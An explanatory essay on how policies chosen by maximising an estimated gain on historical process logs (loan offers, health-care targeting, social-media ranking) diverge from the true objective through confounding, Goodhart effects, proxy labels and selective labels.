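# Optimising an estimated gain on historical logs: how interventions driven by predicted scores miss the true objective

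## From a predicted score to an intervention

Many organisations use predictive models to decide which open cases should get extra attention. A bank phones the loan applicants who seem likely to withdraw, a town hall sends reminder letters to the residents most likely to miss a tax deadline, and a railway inspects the track most likely to fail. Usually, a model scores the cases, a formula turns the scores and some costs into an expected benefit, and the organisation adopts whichever rule for acting has the highest expected benefit on its past records. Researchers who study business processes call this prescriptive process monitoring. *Prescriptive process monitoring*, a review in PeerJ Computer Science, covers 37 papers on it.

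The benefit is estimated from records of what the organisation used to do. So a rule can look excellent by that estimate but achieve little once staff follow it, or achieve something that nobody in charge wanted.

The example throughout is a loan process. A customer applies, an employee checks the documents, and the bank sends an offer. The case ends well for the bank if the customer takes the loan, and badly if the customer declines or the bank turns the application down. While the application is open, a model estimates how likely a bad end is, and staff may step in with a second offer. Shoush and Dumas (2022) study this setting in *When to intervene?*, using BPIC2017, a public file of real records that covers 31,413 applications to a Dutch financial institution and about 1.2 million events. They set the cost of a bad end at 20 and the cost of a second offer at 1, figures that don't come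 from a bank's accounts. In an earlier paper on the same file, *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Resource Constraints* (2021), they tried several costs between 1 and 20 for a bad end, found that the gain rose with the cost, and kept 20.

### The terms, in one loan process

A log records past cases: what the bank knew about each applicant, what its staff did, and how the application ended. Each line of BPIC2017, one such log, gives an application's number, an activity such as "create offer", and a time, often with details such as the employee who did the work.

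An intervention is an action that staff take on a case to change its outcome, here the second offer. Shoush and Dumas took the idea from the winning report of a data competition on this log, which linked extra offers to more completed loans. Both of their papers label the applications with only one offer T = 1, although elsewhere in the papers T = 1 means that the bank intervened. They probably mean that these customers could still get a second offer. Anyone who reuses the log has to decide which applications count as treated, because swapping the two labels flips the sign of every estimated effect.

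A policy is a rule that says which cases receive the intervention, and when. "Make a second offer to every applicant who has been silent for a week" is a policy. Timing matters because waiting can increase the gain. In an illustration by Shoush and Dumas, an application with an expected gain of 7 now and 12 at its next step should wait, while one with an expected gain of 5 now and 1 later should get the offer at once. The bank also had a policy, written or unwritten, while the log was being recorded. This logging policy determined which customers appear in the log with a second offer and which without.

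The decision uses two scores. The risk score is the predicted probability that the application ends badly. The effect score is the predicted change in that probability if the bank makes the second offer. Shoush and Dumas count a fall as positive, so an effect score of 0.10 means that the offer should lower a risk of 0.6 to 0.5. The effect score estimates the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average difference that the intervention makes among cases with the same recorded features. Shoush and Dumas train separate models for risk and effect on the same log.

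The effect score is much harder to get right than the risk score. If a customer receives a second offer and accepts it, the log can't show whether she would have taken the first offer had the bank waited. What would have happened under the action the bank did not take is called the counterfactual outcome. A risk model's predictions can be checked against recorded outcomes, but an effect model predicts the difference between two outcomes, one of which is always missing. De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025), in *SimBank*, built an artificial loan process for this reason. Because they wrote its rules, they can run each application under every possible action and calculate the true difference.

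Analysts who lack a simulator compare customers who got a second offer with customers who did not. This comparison fails under confounding, when a common cause of the intervention and the outcome makes their association differ from the effect. In an invented example, 80% of 100 keen applicants and 40% of 100 lukewarm ones will accept, whether or not they get a second offer. Staff like talking to promising customers, so they make second offers to 80 of the keen applicants and only 20 of the lukewarm ones. In the log, 72 of the 100 customers with a second offer accept, against 48 of the 100 without. The offer appears to raise acceptance by 24 percentage points, although its real effect is zero. If the log records keenness, an analyst can remove this bias by comparing keen customers with keen and lukewarm with lukewarm. The bias remains if staff only heard keenness in a customer's voice on the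 phone and did not record it. De Moor and colleagues point out that extra offers go together with higher acceptance in the real log, but that nobody has validated from outside the data that the offers cause it.

Comparing like with like requires overlap, which means that the log contains both treated and untreated cases of every kind the policy will meet. *SCOPE* (2025) contains a partly artificial version of the BPIC2017 process in which the bank decides whether to call a customer about incomplete files. The simulated bank calls if the loan is for a car or takes over another loan, and if the application's earlier steps took longer than 4,025 time units on average. Loan type and the pace of the earlier steps also determine how much time a call saves, so the rule confounds the comparison between cases with and without a call. If the bank always followed the rule, every car loan with slow earlier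 steps would have received a call, and an analyst would have no evidence of what waiting would have done for those loans, whatever model they fitted.

### The gain function

A gain function is a formula that turns scores, costs and benefits into the expected benefit of intervening. Shoush and Dumas build theirs by comparing two expected costs. If the bank does nothing, it loses 20 with a probability equal to the risk score:

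cost without the offer = risk × 20

If it makes the second offer, the probability falls by the effect score and the bank pays 1 for the offer:

cost with the offer = (risk − effect) × 20 + 1

The gain is the cost that the offer saves, so one subtracts the lower line from the upper:

gain = risk × 20 − (risk − effect) × 20 − 1 = effect × 20 − 1

The risk score cancels out, leaving an expression that depends only on the effect and is positive only when the effect exceeds 1/20 (0.05). This threshold is the break-even effect. In general, it equals the cost of the intervention divided by the cost of the bad outcome.

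For an applicant with a risk score of 0.6 and an effect score of 0.10, doing nothing costs 0.6 × 20 = 12 on average. The offer lowers the risk to 0.5, so the average cost is 0.5 × 20 = 10 plus 1 for the offer, or 11. The gain is 1. For an applicant with a risk score of 0.9 and the same effect score, the two costs are 18 and 17, so the gain is again 1.

Shoush and Dumas work through a table of applications in the 2021 paper, using the same formula and costs. The results for four of the applications are as follows.

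| Application | Risk | Effect | Cost without offer | Cost with offer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.12 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.13 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 3.4 |

Application A has the lowest risk of the four and by far the highest gain. The paper's table also includes applications C and F. Application C has a risk of 0.4 and gets no gain, because the method considers only cases with a risk above a threshold, 0.5 in this illustration, and an effect above 0. The risk score therefore still helps determine which cases are considered, even though it has dropped out of the gain formula. An effect of 0.15 for C would have meant a gain of 2, better than B or D, but the method would never have computed it. Application F has an effect of −1.2, which is impossible for a change in a probability. This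 error does no harm here because the method excludes negative effects, but the formula itself would still produce a gain from that number or from an impossibly large positive effect.

Risk still matters because it limits the effect of an offer, which cannot reduce a customer's chance of leaving below zero. If an offer must reduce that chance by 5 percentage points to break even, it will lose money on a customer whose chance is 3%. But if separately trained models estimate risk and effect, the estimated effect can be larger than the estimated risk.

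The formula's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every lost customer is an equal loss, that every offer is an equal expense and, most importantly, that the effect score equals the actual effect. Shoush and Dumas state this last assumption in both papers and name unobserved confounders as a reason it may fail. The 2022 method also filters out cases where the risk prediction is uncertain, but this doesn't address uncertainty about the effect, on which the gain depends.

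### Alarm systems, which take the effect as given

Earlier work in the field did not use effect scores. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that raises an alarm when the risk score reaches a threshold, and an employee then intervenes. Its cost model distinguishes four situations. A case with no alarm costs nothing if it ends well and the full cost of the bad outcome if it does not. If an alarm is raised on a case that would have ended well anyway, the cost is the intervention plus a "compensation", such as the business lost when a bank blocks a customer's credit card for no reason. If the case was heading for a bad outcome, the cost is the intervention plus any damage it failed to prevent. The user supplies the share of the damage that the intervention prevents, called the mitigation effectiveness, as a number between 0 and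 1.

With the loan costs and no compensation, the expected gain from an alarm is then

gain = risk × effectiveness × 20 − 1

This is Shoush and Dumas's formula, with the product of risk and effectiveness replacing the effect that a model estimates for each applicant. Risk does not cancel here because the cost model assumes that the intervention removes the same share of everyone's risk. At an effectiveness of 0.5, the applicant with risk 0.9 has an effect of 0.45, and the applicant with risk 0.6 has an effect of 0.30. Ranking customers by risk is right if the assumption holds, but it sends offers to the wrong people if the customers most likely to leave have already decided to go.

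Teinemaa and colleagues choose the threshold by experiment instead of computing it from the formula. They train the risk model on one part of the log, try thresholds on another part, keep the one with the lowest total cost, and test it on the most recent fifth of the cases. An advantage of this procedure is that the risk scores only need to rank the cases sensibly, even if they are inaccurate as probabilities. They also derive a necessary condition for the system to reduce total cost: effectiveness times the cost of the bad outcome must exceed the cost of the intervention. With costs of 20 and 1, effectiveness must exceed 0.05, the same figure as before.

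Setting the effectiveness by hand is more reasonable for some processes than for others. In one case from Teinemaa and colleagues, an agency that pays unemployment benefits wants to catch people who have found work without reporting it. If the agency stops the payments after three months of six, it saves the other three, so the effectiveness can be calculated almost directly from the payments. The effectiveness of a second loan offer depends on how the customer reacts, which can't be calculated this way. In their main test on the loan log, Teinemaa and colleagues let effectiveness fall in a straight line from nearly 1 at the first event of a case to 0 at the last. For an application of 35 events, the median length, an alarm after the first event is therefore assumed to prevent about 97% of the expected loss. When the bad outcome cost far more than the intervention, the cheapest policy in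 their experiments was to raise an alarm on every case. That result follows largely from the assumed effectiveness and gives little information about how customers react.

Their analysis of when the system is worth using also assumes that nobody intervened in the logged cases. But staff at the Dutch lender were already calling customers and making extra offers, so some logged applications may have ended well because of an intervention, and the alarm model would classify those customers as safe.

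*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) extended the system with several kinds of alarm, a delay so that a momentary spike in the risk score does not trigger an alarm, and different thresholds for early and late stages of a case. The user still supplied the costs and effectiveness. These additions usually lowered costs on the test cases. But on a log of Italian traffic fines, under some cost settings, the simple system learned a threshold so high that it never raised an alarm, while the version with two thresholds did raise alarms and cost more than doing nothing. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, because the additional threshold had fitted chance patterns in the cases used for tuning. So even when the effect of an intervention is fixed by assumption, searching past records for the best policy can select one that is worse than doing nothing.

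### Three quantities and two gaps

The estimated gain, the realised gain and the true objective are different quantities. The estimated gain is what a policy would achieve according to the gain function, computed from scores and the log. The realised gain is what the policy achieves on the measured outcome when staff carry it out. The true objective is what the people responsible want, whether or not anybody measures it.

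Suppose the bank's policy picks 1,000 applicants, each with an effect score of 0.10, for an estimated gain of 1,000. If the second offer lowers their risk by only 0.04 on average, each offer brings in 0.8 and costs 1, so the realised gain is −200. The difference of 1,200 is the estimation gap. It can come from noise in the scores, confounding, a lack of overlap, or customers who behave differently once the policy is running. Readers cannot see the gap in published totals when researchers add up the gain by assuming the effect scores are accurate, as Shoush and Dumas do in their papers.

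The objective gap is the difference between the realised gain and the true objective. A bank wants more than signatures. It wants loans that earn money, to people who can repay them, and perhaps customers who come back. A second offer at a lower rate might win many signatures but lose money on each loan. De Moor and colleagues simulate a process in which the target is the profit on the loan, which depends on the amount, the interest rate, the costs, the time taken and the client's quality. This target is closer to what a bank wants than a count of accepted offers, though they leave out default for simplicity.

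The estimation gap and the objective gap need different remedies. If the bank makes second offers to a random half of its applicants, it will learn how the offers affect acceptance, which narrows the estimation gap. But even a perfect experiment won't narrow the objective gap if the bank records only acceptance. Switching the target from acceptance to long-run profit may well widen the estimation gap, because profit takes longer to observe and varies more from loan to loan.

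### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Both gaps tend to grow when someone optimises hard, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

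As a slogan, Goodhart's law gives little help in working out what will go wrong and where. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split it into four mechanisms. In their model, a decision-maker has a goal but sees only a proxy for it, and accepts only states of the world where the proxy exceeds some threshold. For the estimation gap, the proxy is the estimated gain, the goal is the realised gain, and the accepted states are the applications the bank selects. For the objective gap, the proxy is the realised gain and the goal is the true objective. The same mechanisms can operate in both gaps.

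The regressional variant requires only noise. The proxy equals the goal plus an error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. Suppose a second offer lowers every applicant's risk by exactly 0.05, which just breaks even, and the effect model is too high by 0.05 for half the applicants and too low by 0.05 for the rest. Its scores are right on average, but the policy treats the applicants who score 0.10, expects a gain of 1 from each, and gets 0. The same problem can arise whenever the bank picks the best-looking cases, or the best-looking of many policies. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes it as the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it by pulling extreme estimates back toward the average. The two judgements are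 compatible because the correction removes the bias from the estimate but does not show the bank which of its scores were wrong.

How much harm follows depends on the shape of the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form holds depends on the distribution of large errors, and that long tails favour the strong form. Optimising an effect model that is occasionally wrong by a huge amount is therefore worse than optimising one that is often slightly wrong.

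In the extremal variant, selecting for high scores leads to cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the log shows that second offers work better the longer a customer has been silent, but staff never waited more than three weeks. A model that extends this trend gives its highest scores to customers who have been silent for two months. Many of them have signed with a competitor by then, and Shoush and Dumas note that a second offer to such a customer is counterproductive. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The model may be too simple for a relationship that bends outside the observed range, or the process itself may change there, as it does when the customer signs elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and considers the extremal one harder to anticipate. The risk arises when a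 policy moves beyond the cases that the log covers, where overlap fails.

Selection alone is enough for both of these, but the causal variant requires that someone act on the system, and it undermines the step of learning effects from the log. In the example of the keen and lukewarm applicants above, the number of offers correlates with acceptance because keenness drives both. When the bank starts to set the number of offers itself, that link breaks and acceptance does not change. The estimated gain was 0.24 × 20 − 1 = 3.8 per offer, but the realised gain is −1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned scores for the quality of written answers, gives an example of the same form. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, but someone who selects for length then gets longer answers that are no better.

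Manheim and Garrabrant add that a causal failure can occur even when the model is correct, because the action itself can change the relationship. In their example, someone builds windmills based on measured wind speeds, which the windmills then reduce. Something similar happens in the loan simulation in *SCOPE*. Calls save more time on slow applications, and the first call speeds up the application, so a second call saves less time than it would have without the first. A bank that estimates the savings from each call separately and adds them up will overstate the total.

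The adversarial variant needs a second party with goals of its own. Once applicants learn that hesitation brings a cheaper second offer, some who would have signed at once will hold out for it. The risk scores rise, the bank makes more offers, and more of the people who get them accept, but the bank is paying to win customers who would have signed anyway. Staff can produce the same result if their bonus depends on "rescued" applications, because they can neglect a safe one until the system flags it. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures that an incentive provokes cobra effects, after the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. These reactions begin only after the policy does, so testing the policy on an earlier log will not reveal them.

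## Choosing the outcome to predict and the costs to count

The objective gap can arise long before any customer reacts to the policy, when the bank chooses which column of the log the models should predict. The loan log ends when the customer takes the loan or the application fails, so it doesn't record what a loan later earned. The bank therefore has the models predict acceptance, because it is the recorded outcome closest to profit.

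Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, distinguish the construct, which is what a decision-maker cares about, from the target variable, which is the recorded variable that stands in for it. Machine-learning researchers also call the target variable the label. For example, an employer who wants good flight attendants may predict which applicants will stay for a year. A court that wants to know who will commit a crime gets a prediction of who will be arrested again. An agency that resettles refugees may count who has a job after 90 days, although it cares about their welfare more broadly.

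Often the construct is impossible to observe or has no precise definition. The people who build the system may also want something different from everyone else. Wang and colleagues mention police who want to write many speeding tickets when society wants safer roads. These mismatches can arise even if the log is accurate and complete, which many logs aren't.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong outcome

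Suppose the bank has a perfect effect model for acceptance and enough staff to make 100 second offers, each at a lower interest rate and a cost of 1. An offer raises the chance of acceptance by 0.20 for customers who compare prices and by 0.10 for customers who are busy. A loan earns 4 from a price-comparer and 15 from a busy customer, but the gain function counts every acceptance as worth 20. The estimated gain per offer is therefore 0.20 × 20 − 1 = 3 for price-comparers and 0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1 for busy customers, so the bank sends all 100 offers to price-comparers. It wins 20 more loans, as predicted, but they earn 80 and the offers cost 100, so the bank loses 20. Sending the offers to busy customers would have won 10 more loans, earning 150 for the same cost.

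The bank's model in this example is already perfect, so there is no estimation gap for a better model to close. With imperfect models, predicting the target variable better can even make things worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this for models that predict arrests because nobody can observe crimes directly. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little influence on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer crimes to build up the same record there. But the police are still more likely to arrest that person again. A model that includes the neighbourhood therefore predicts arrests better and crimes worse.

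They also prove a general result, which compares a simple model of the proxy with a fuller model that has additional features:

increase in error on the true outcome = improvement on the proxy − 2 × covariance

Both errors are average squared errors. The covariance measures how far the fuller model's predictions rise and fall with the true outcome among cases with the same values for the simple model's features. If it is zero, the additional features increase the error on the true outcome by as much as they reduce the error on the proxy. If it is negative, they increase the error on the true outcome by even more. More features do help when the proxy equals the true outcome plus independent noise, which people tend to have in mind when they give a model every available column. An analyst usually can't calculate the covariance, because the true outcome is missing from the log, so she has to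 reason about how the proxy data were produced, for instance about where the police patrol.

### Comparing candidate outcomes

The bank can check for a mismatch between a target and its true objective before it commits to that target. It should first write down the objective in a sentence that doesn't mention the log, such as "loans that earn money over their lifetime, to people who can afford them". Then it can list the outcomes it records or could start recording, and note where each one differs from the objective and for which customers. For the loan process, the list might look like this.

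| Candidate outcome | Where it parts from the objective | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Customer takes the loan | Leaves out the price and repayment | Customers who want a discount; customers with weak finances |
| Expected profit on the day of signing | Leaves out default and early repayment | Customers with weak finances; customers who refinance soon |
| Profit after three years | Arrives late and leaves out later years | Customers with long loans |

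It matters which customers the error affects most, because an error that is larger for some moves them up or down the ranking. An error of the same size for everyone would leave the ranking unchanged.

Finally, the bank should train a model on each candidate outcome, rank the same applicants with each model, and compare the lists of top-ranked applicants. If the lists largely agree, the choice of outcome matters little and the bank can use whichever is easiest to measure. If they differ, the bank should look at the applicants who appear on some lists but not others and ask which list it would defend. Measures of predictive accuracy can't replace this comparison, as a study of American health care showed.

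### Health costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. Outsiders can rarely study such a product closely, but these researchers had its inputs, scores and target variable, along with the patients' medical records. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

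The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average that following year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients' diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe at a given score.

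The difference arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate Black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, demands from jobs and child care, and distrust of the health system.

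The researchers simulated selection without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, changing only the outcome predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%.

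| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own outcome, but none does badly on the others, and an analyst who looked only at the two middle columns might have called the choice a matter of taste. The last column nearly doubles from top to bottom. (The 46.5% in the simulation is higher than any of these figures, but the simulation used patients' actual illness, which a model has to predict.)

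The manufacturer's choice to predict costs was an ordinary one. The programme exists partly to reduce costs, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for the true objective, since the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones whom extra nursing would help most. But when a patient struggles to get care, the count falls less directly than spending does, if it falls at all.

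After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to include similar improvements in a later version of the product. It reports no results for patients selected using a relabelled version, so the 84% reduction doesn't show whether care changed.

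Policymakers and researchers have since taken up the problem. In 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research body, to review the use of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a tool called AEquity and tests it on the same three outcomes. The researchers drew 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, from the available records, about 3% of the total. They concluded that this sample was large enough for the tool to identify the least biased outcome. If that holds elsewhere, an organisation could use a small sample to compare outcomes at the start of a project, though only outcomes that have been recorded.

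### Adding up several predicted scores

An organisation that distrusts any single outcome may predict several and add them up. Social-media companies do this on a very large scale. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, their goal is to keep users entertained so that they see more advertising, but that goal is no help in deciding which post to show to which person at a given moment. So the companies predict reactions that they can count. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a post. The score of a post is then a gain function with many terms:

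score = weight of a like × chance of a like + weight of a reply × chance of a reply + …

The weights given to predicted outcomes can matter more than the predictions themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that X (formerly Twitter) gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for a like and 27 for any reply, angry or friendly, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86 and appears first. Even if all four predictions are exactly right, these scores reflect the posts' value only if a reply really is worth 27 likes to somebody.

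Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether such a ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. Comparing the two sets separates the ranking's influence from the user's own choice of accounts.

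Participants rated the engagement-ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent posts (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the answers). For political posts, they rated the ranking's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political posts it selected also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Across the whole selection, hostility toward the other political side was 0.24 standard deviations higher, and participants felt worse about that side after reading.

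In Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the policy worked on the measured outcome. Whether there is an objective gap depends on whose objective counts. The gap is large for a user who wants a calmer feed, but there may be none for a company that wants advertising revenue.

The researchers also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by the user's answers. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer posts by the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. The proportion of political posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. So stated preference is a proxy too, and a company that also wants users to hear opposing views would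 have to count exposure to those views separately. The engagement ranking had already chosen about half of the posts in this small pool, so a platform with millions of posts to draw on might do better.

Epstein and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch in the individual signals. In autumn 2024 they compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in the posts they saw. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with the users' own, at −0.15. In the main sample the mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

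People's likes agreed with their values, at about 0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans. Their replies hardly did, at −0.07 and 0.06, perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. X would then give the most weight to the signal that least reflects what users value. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, and the dataset contained 961 reactions from 149 people. The researchers call for a causal test.

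Platforms could ask people more often what they want. According to Milli and colleagues, many already predict users' answers to survey questions about single posts and use these predictions in the ranking, which has sometimes improved user retention. But survey answers are scarcer than clicks and therefore harder to predict, so engagement still dominates the ranking. The trade-off between the two gaps recurs here, because the outcome closer to the objective has less data.

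### Costs left out and weights set wrong

The loan example's gain function has only two amounts, 20 for a lost customer and 1 for an offer. Suppose that a needless offer, meaning one to a customer who would have taken the loan anyway, also does harm worth 3, because the bank gives that customer a lower rate for nothing. The chance that an offer is needless is 1 minus the risk, so

gain = effect × 20 − 1 − 3 × (1 − risk)

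This is the "compensation" from the alarm systems, added to a formula that estimates the effect for each applicant. The next table applies the resulting formula to the two applicants from the first calculation with an effect of 0.10, here called P and Q, and to the four from Shoush and Dumas's example. The last column shows the result if every offer causes the harm, for instance because all customers find the extra call a nuisance.

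| Applicant | Risk | Effect | Gain without the harm | Gain if needless offers do harm | Gain if every offer does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Q | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 3.65 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 0.32 | −1.6 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.13 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.22 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

P and Q were equally good candidates for an offer before the harm from needless offers was counted. With that harm included, the bank should still make the offer to Q but not to P, who has a 40% chance of signing anyway. If every offer does harm, only A and E are worth the expense. Even if every score were correct, a bank that ignored the harm from needless offers and made 1,000 offers to customers like P would report an estimated gain of 1,000 but lose 200.

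The gain now depends on the risk score, which had previously cancelled out. The break-even effect was 0.05 for everyone and is now 0.20 − 0.15 × risk, which is 0.11 at a risk of 0.6 and 0.065 at a risk of 0.9. An offer is no longer worth making to customers whose effect lies between 0.05 and this new threshold. Because an offer can't reduce a customer's risk below zero, no offer is worth making to anyone with a risk below about 0.17.

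A wrong weight does similar damage. If a lost customer costs the bank 8 instead of 20, and offers do no additional harm, the break-even effect rises to 1/8, or 0.125. P, Q and B then lose their offers, and D barely keeps its offer, with a gain of 0.04. Using one figure for all customers gives most of them the wrong weight, because a large loan is worth more than a small one.

The bank can't learn from the log how bad a needless discount or an annoyed customer is, so someone has to decide. The decision is easier to discuss if the bank first recalculates the gains under several plausible values for each. A and E get an offer under every assumption tried here, so nobody needs to argue about them. The choice of values matters for P, Q, B and D, and the bank may learn more about its objective by looking at those applicants one by one than by debating whether the right value is 2 or 3.

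### The case against predictive optimisation

Problems of this kind lead Wang and colleagues to a harsher conclusion, that predictive optimisation is presumptively illegitimate. They define it as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The bank's second offers fit this definition, but a railway's choice of track to inspect does not, because it isn't a decision about people. They gathered 47 potential examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight consequential ones that were still in use. They argue that developers should have to show that such a system does no harm, whereas critics now have to show that it does.

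Their argument relies on the developers' own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A mismatch between the target a model predicts and the construct it stands for weakens the claim to accuracy, and also the claim to fairness if the mismatch is larger for one race than another. Even a good prediction may lead to a bad decision. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and tutoring won't change that. Data from one place may not suit another, and many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. In one of their examples, the healthcare software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, but researchers later measured 0.63 in practice.

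The remaining objections concern unequal error rates between groups, people who change their behaviour to get a better score, and the right to contest a decision. Handling such challenges takes staff time that automation was supposed to save. Wang and colleagues argue that developers can't fix these faults without giving up what made prediction attractive. For example, a lender could run experiments to learn how its decisions affect repayment, but it would wait years for the results, and the system would no longer be cheap and ready to use. They report evidence for each objection in all eight cases, though they call some of it only partial.

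People rely on proxies too. A bank employee who phones the applicants who sound keen is using tone of voice as a proxy, but nobody has written down what it stands for, so nobody can check it against the bank's objective. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and written rules as often crude and seldom tested. So even if a model's target is imperfect, an organisation wouldn't necessarily decide better without the model.

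In the health-cost study, doctors had a say in who entered the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Selecting the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. In this case, a better label would have changed the share of Black patients far more than human review did. But the doctors were responding to a list that the cost algorithm had produced, so we can't tell from these figures whom they would have chosen without it.

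The comparison should also include simple rules. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas that a person can work out by hand were nearly as accurate as machine-learning models across a range of tasks. They also cite a study in which a model with two inputs performed nearly as well as COMPAS, a tool with 137 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. A bank should therefore compare its gain-based policy with both its staff's current practice and a simple rule, such as making a second offer to everyone who has been silent for a week, and judge all three by profit rather than acceptance.

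The reply is right that a proxy alone doesn't disqualify a predictive system, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof back to the critics. Normally only the organisation and its supplier have the scores, the target variable and the later outcomes needed for the comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health algorithm because they had all three.

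## Learning from records that past decisions shaped

An organisation can choose the right outcome and still have a wrong record of it, because its own past decisions affect what the log contains. A tax office knows about fraud only where an inspector looked. A hospital's death rates depend on the care it gave. Many entries in a patient's record exist because a doctor was already worried. Acting on a model's scores can therefore lead to poor decisions even when the model predicts such records accurately.

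### Outcomes recorded only where someone looked

Researchers speak of selective labels when an earlier decision determined whether anyone would find out how a case ended. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as a product:

recorded outcome = checked × actual outcome

Here "checked" is 1 if someone found out the outcome and 0 if nobody did. A recorded 0 for fraud can therefore mean that the person was honest or that nobody inspected them.

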